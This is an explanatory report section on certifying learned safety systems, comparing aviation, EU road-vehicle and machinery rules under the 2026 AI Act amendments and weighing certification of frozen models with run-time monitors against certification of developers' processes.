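Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so the Commission has to add those requirements to machinery law by delegated acts. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that how well this works will depend on the precise content of those acts. For instance, a duty to examine training data for gaps would add a great deal to the present regulation.

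The timetable is tight. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by two more. To allow for the full four months, the Commission must adopt the acts by early April 2028, and robot makers would then have only four months' notice of the final text. In *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, IBF Solutions expects a separate request for standards on AI in machinery, which will also take time.

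### The three sectors compared

| | Aviation | Road vehicles in the EU | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | EASA or the FAA | A national approval authority | The manufacturer, or a notified body for self-evolving safety functions |
| Main evidence | Learning assurance, tests and a system safety assessment | Safety case, company audit and three kinds of test | Risk assessment and technical file, with outside examination where compulsory |
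| Learning in service | Outside the proposed rules and the draft standard | Central retraining, with approval of updates that affect an approved system | Allowed within limits fixed in advance |
| Approved so far | First Level 1 approval expected in 2025, outcome unclear | Automated lane keeping since 2021; driverless vehicles in small series | Compulsory outside assessment starts in January 2027 |
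| Next date | Draft standard due on 31 December 2026 | UN regulation due at the end of January 2027 | AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

Machinery law is the most permissive of the three on learning, although aviation has much more detailed methods for assessing learned models. One reason is that a robot behind a fence can usually stop safely, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

### Whether to certify the model or its maker

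Engineers and regulators disagree about what a certificate for a learned system should cover. Some would certify only a frozen model, with a run-time monitor that overrides it when necessary. Others would certify the process that produces the models, or the company that runs that process, and let the company release new versions with little further review.

The argument for freezing models is that test evidence applies only to the version engineers tested. SAE International and EUROCAE take this view in their presentation, which treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or doesn't. A monitor strengthens the case because its guarantee holds however badly the model behaves.

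But a monitor works only for dangers that simple rules can describe, such as excess pressure in the water main, which one line of code can check. A car's monitor would have to distinguish a child from a plastic bag, which would require a camera model about as complex as the one it supervises. A simpler monitor that braked for every radar echo would stop the car for bridges and drink cans. Freezing a model also means that one with a known fault stays in service until the authority approves its replacement.

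Supporters of certifying the developer reply that a learned system's faults mostly come from its data, its training and the decision to release it. They argue that an authority that examines these once can improve every later version, while one that tests each release will always be behind. Aviation already trusts companies in this way, as EASA lets the design companies it has approved sign off their own minor changes.

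A good process can still produce a dangerous model. Suppose a company has released 50 updates and none was dangerous. That shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 6 per cent of its updates are dangerous. At one update a month, a 6 per cent rate would mean a dangerous release about every 17 months.

Trust in a developer can also be misplaced. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The flight-control software involved was written by hand, but a company judging its own learned system would pose the same problem. In medicine, the FDA tested the certification of developers with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, and concluded in 2022 that it would need new legislation to go further.

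For the water controller, the frozen model with a monitor is better, because the main dangers are measurable and the city changes slowly enough for occasional updates to suffice. Approval of automated driving has to rely more on the developer's process, since no simple monitor can replace a car's perception. An audit of the company should only shorten the review of each release, not replace it. Every new version should still pass a fixed set of tests chosen by someone other than the developer, including some the developer has never seen. Neither approach yet offers a sound way to approve a safety function that modifies itself while in use.
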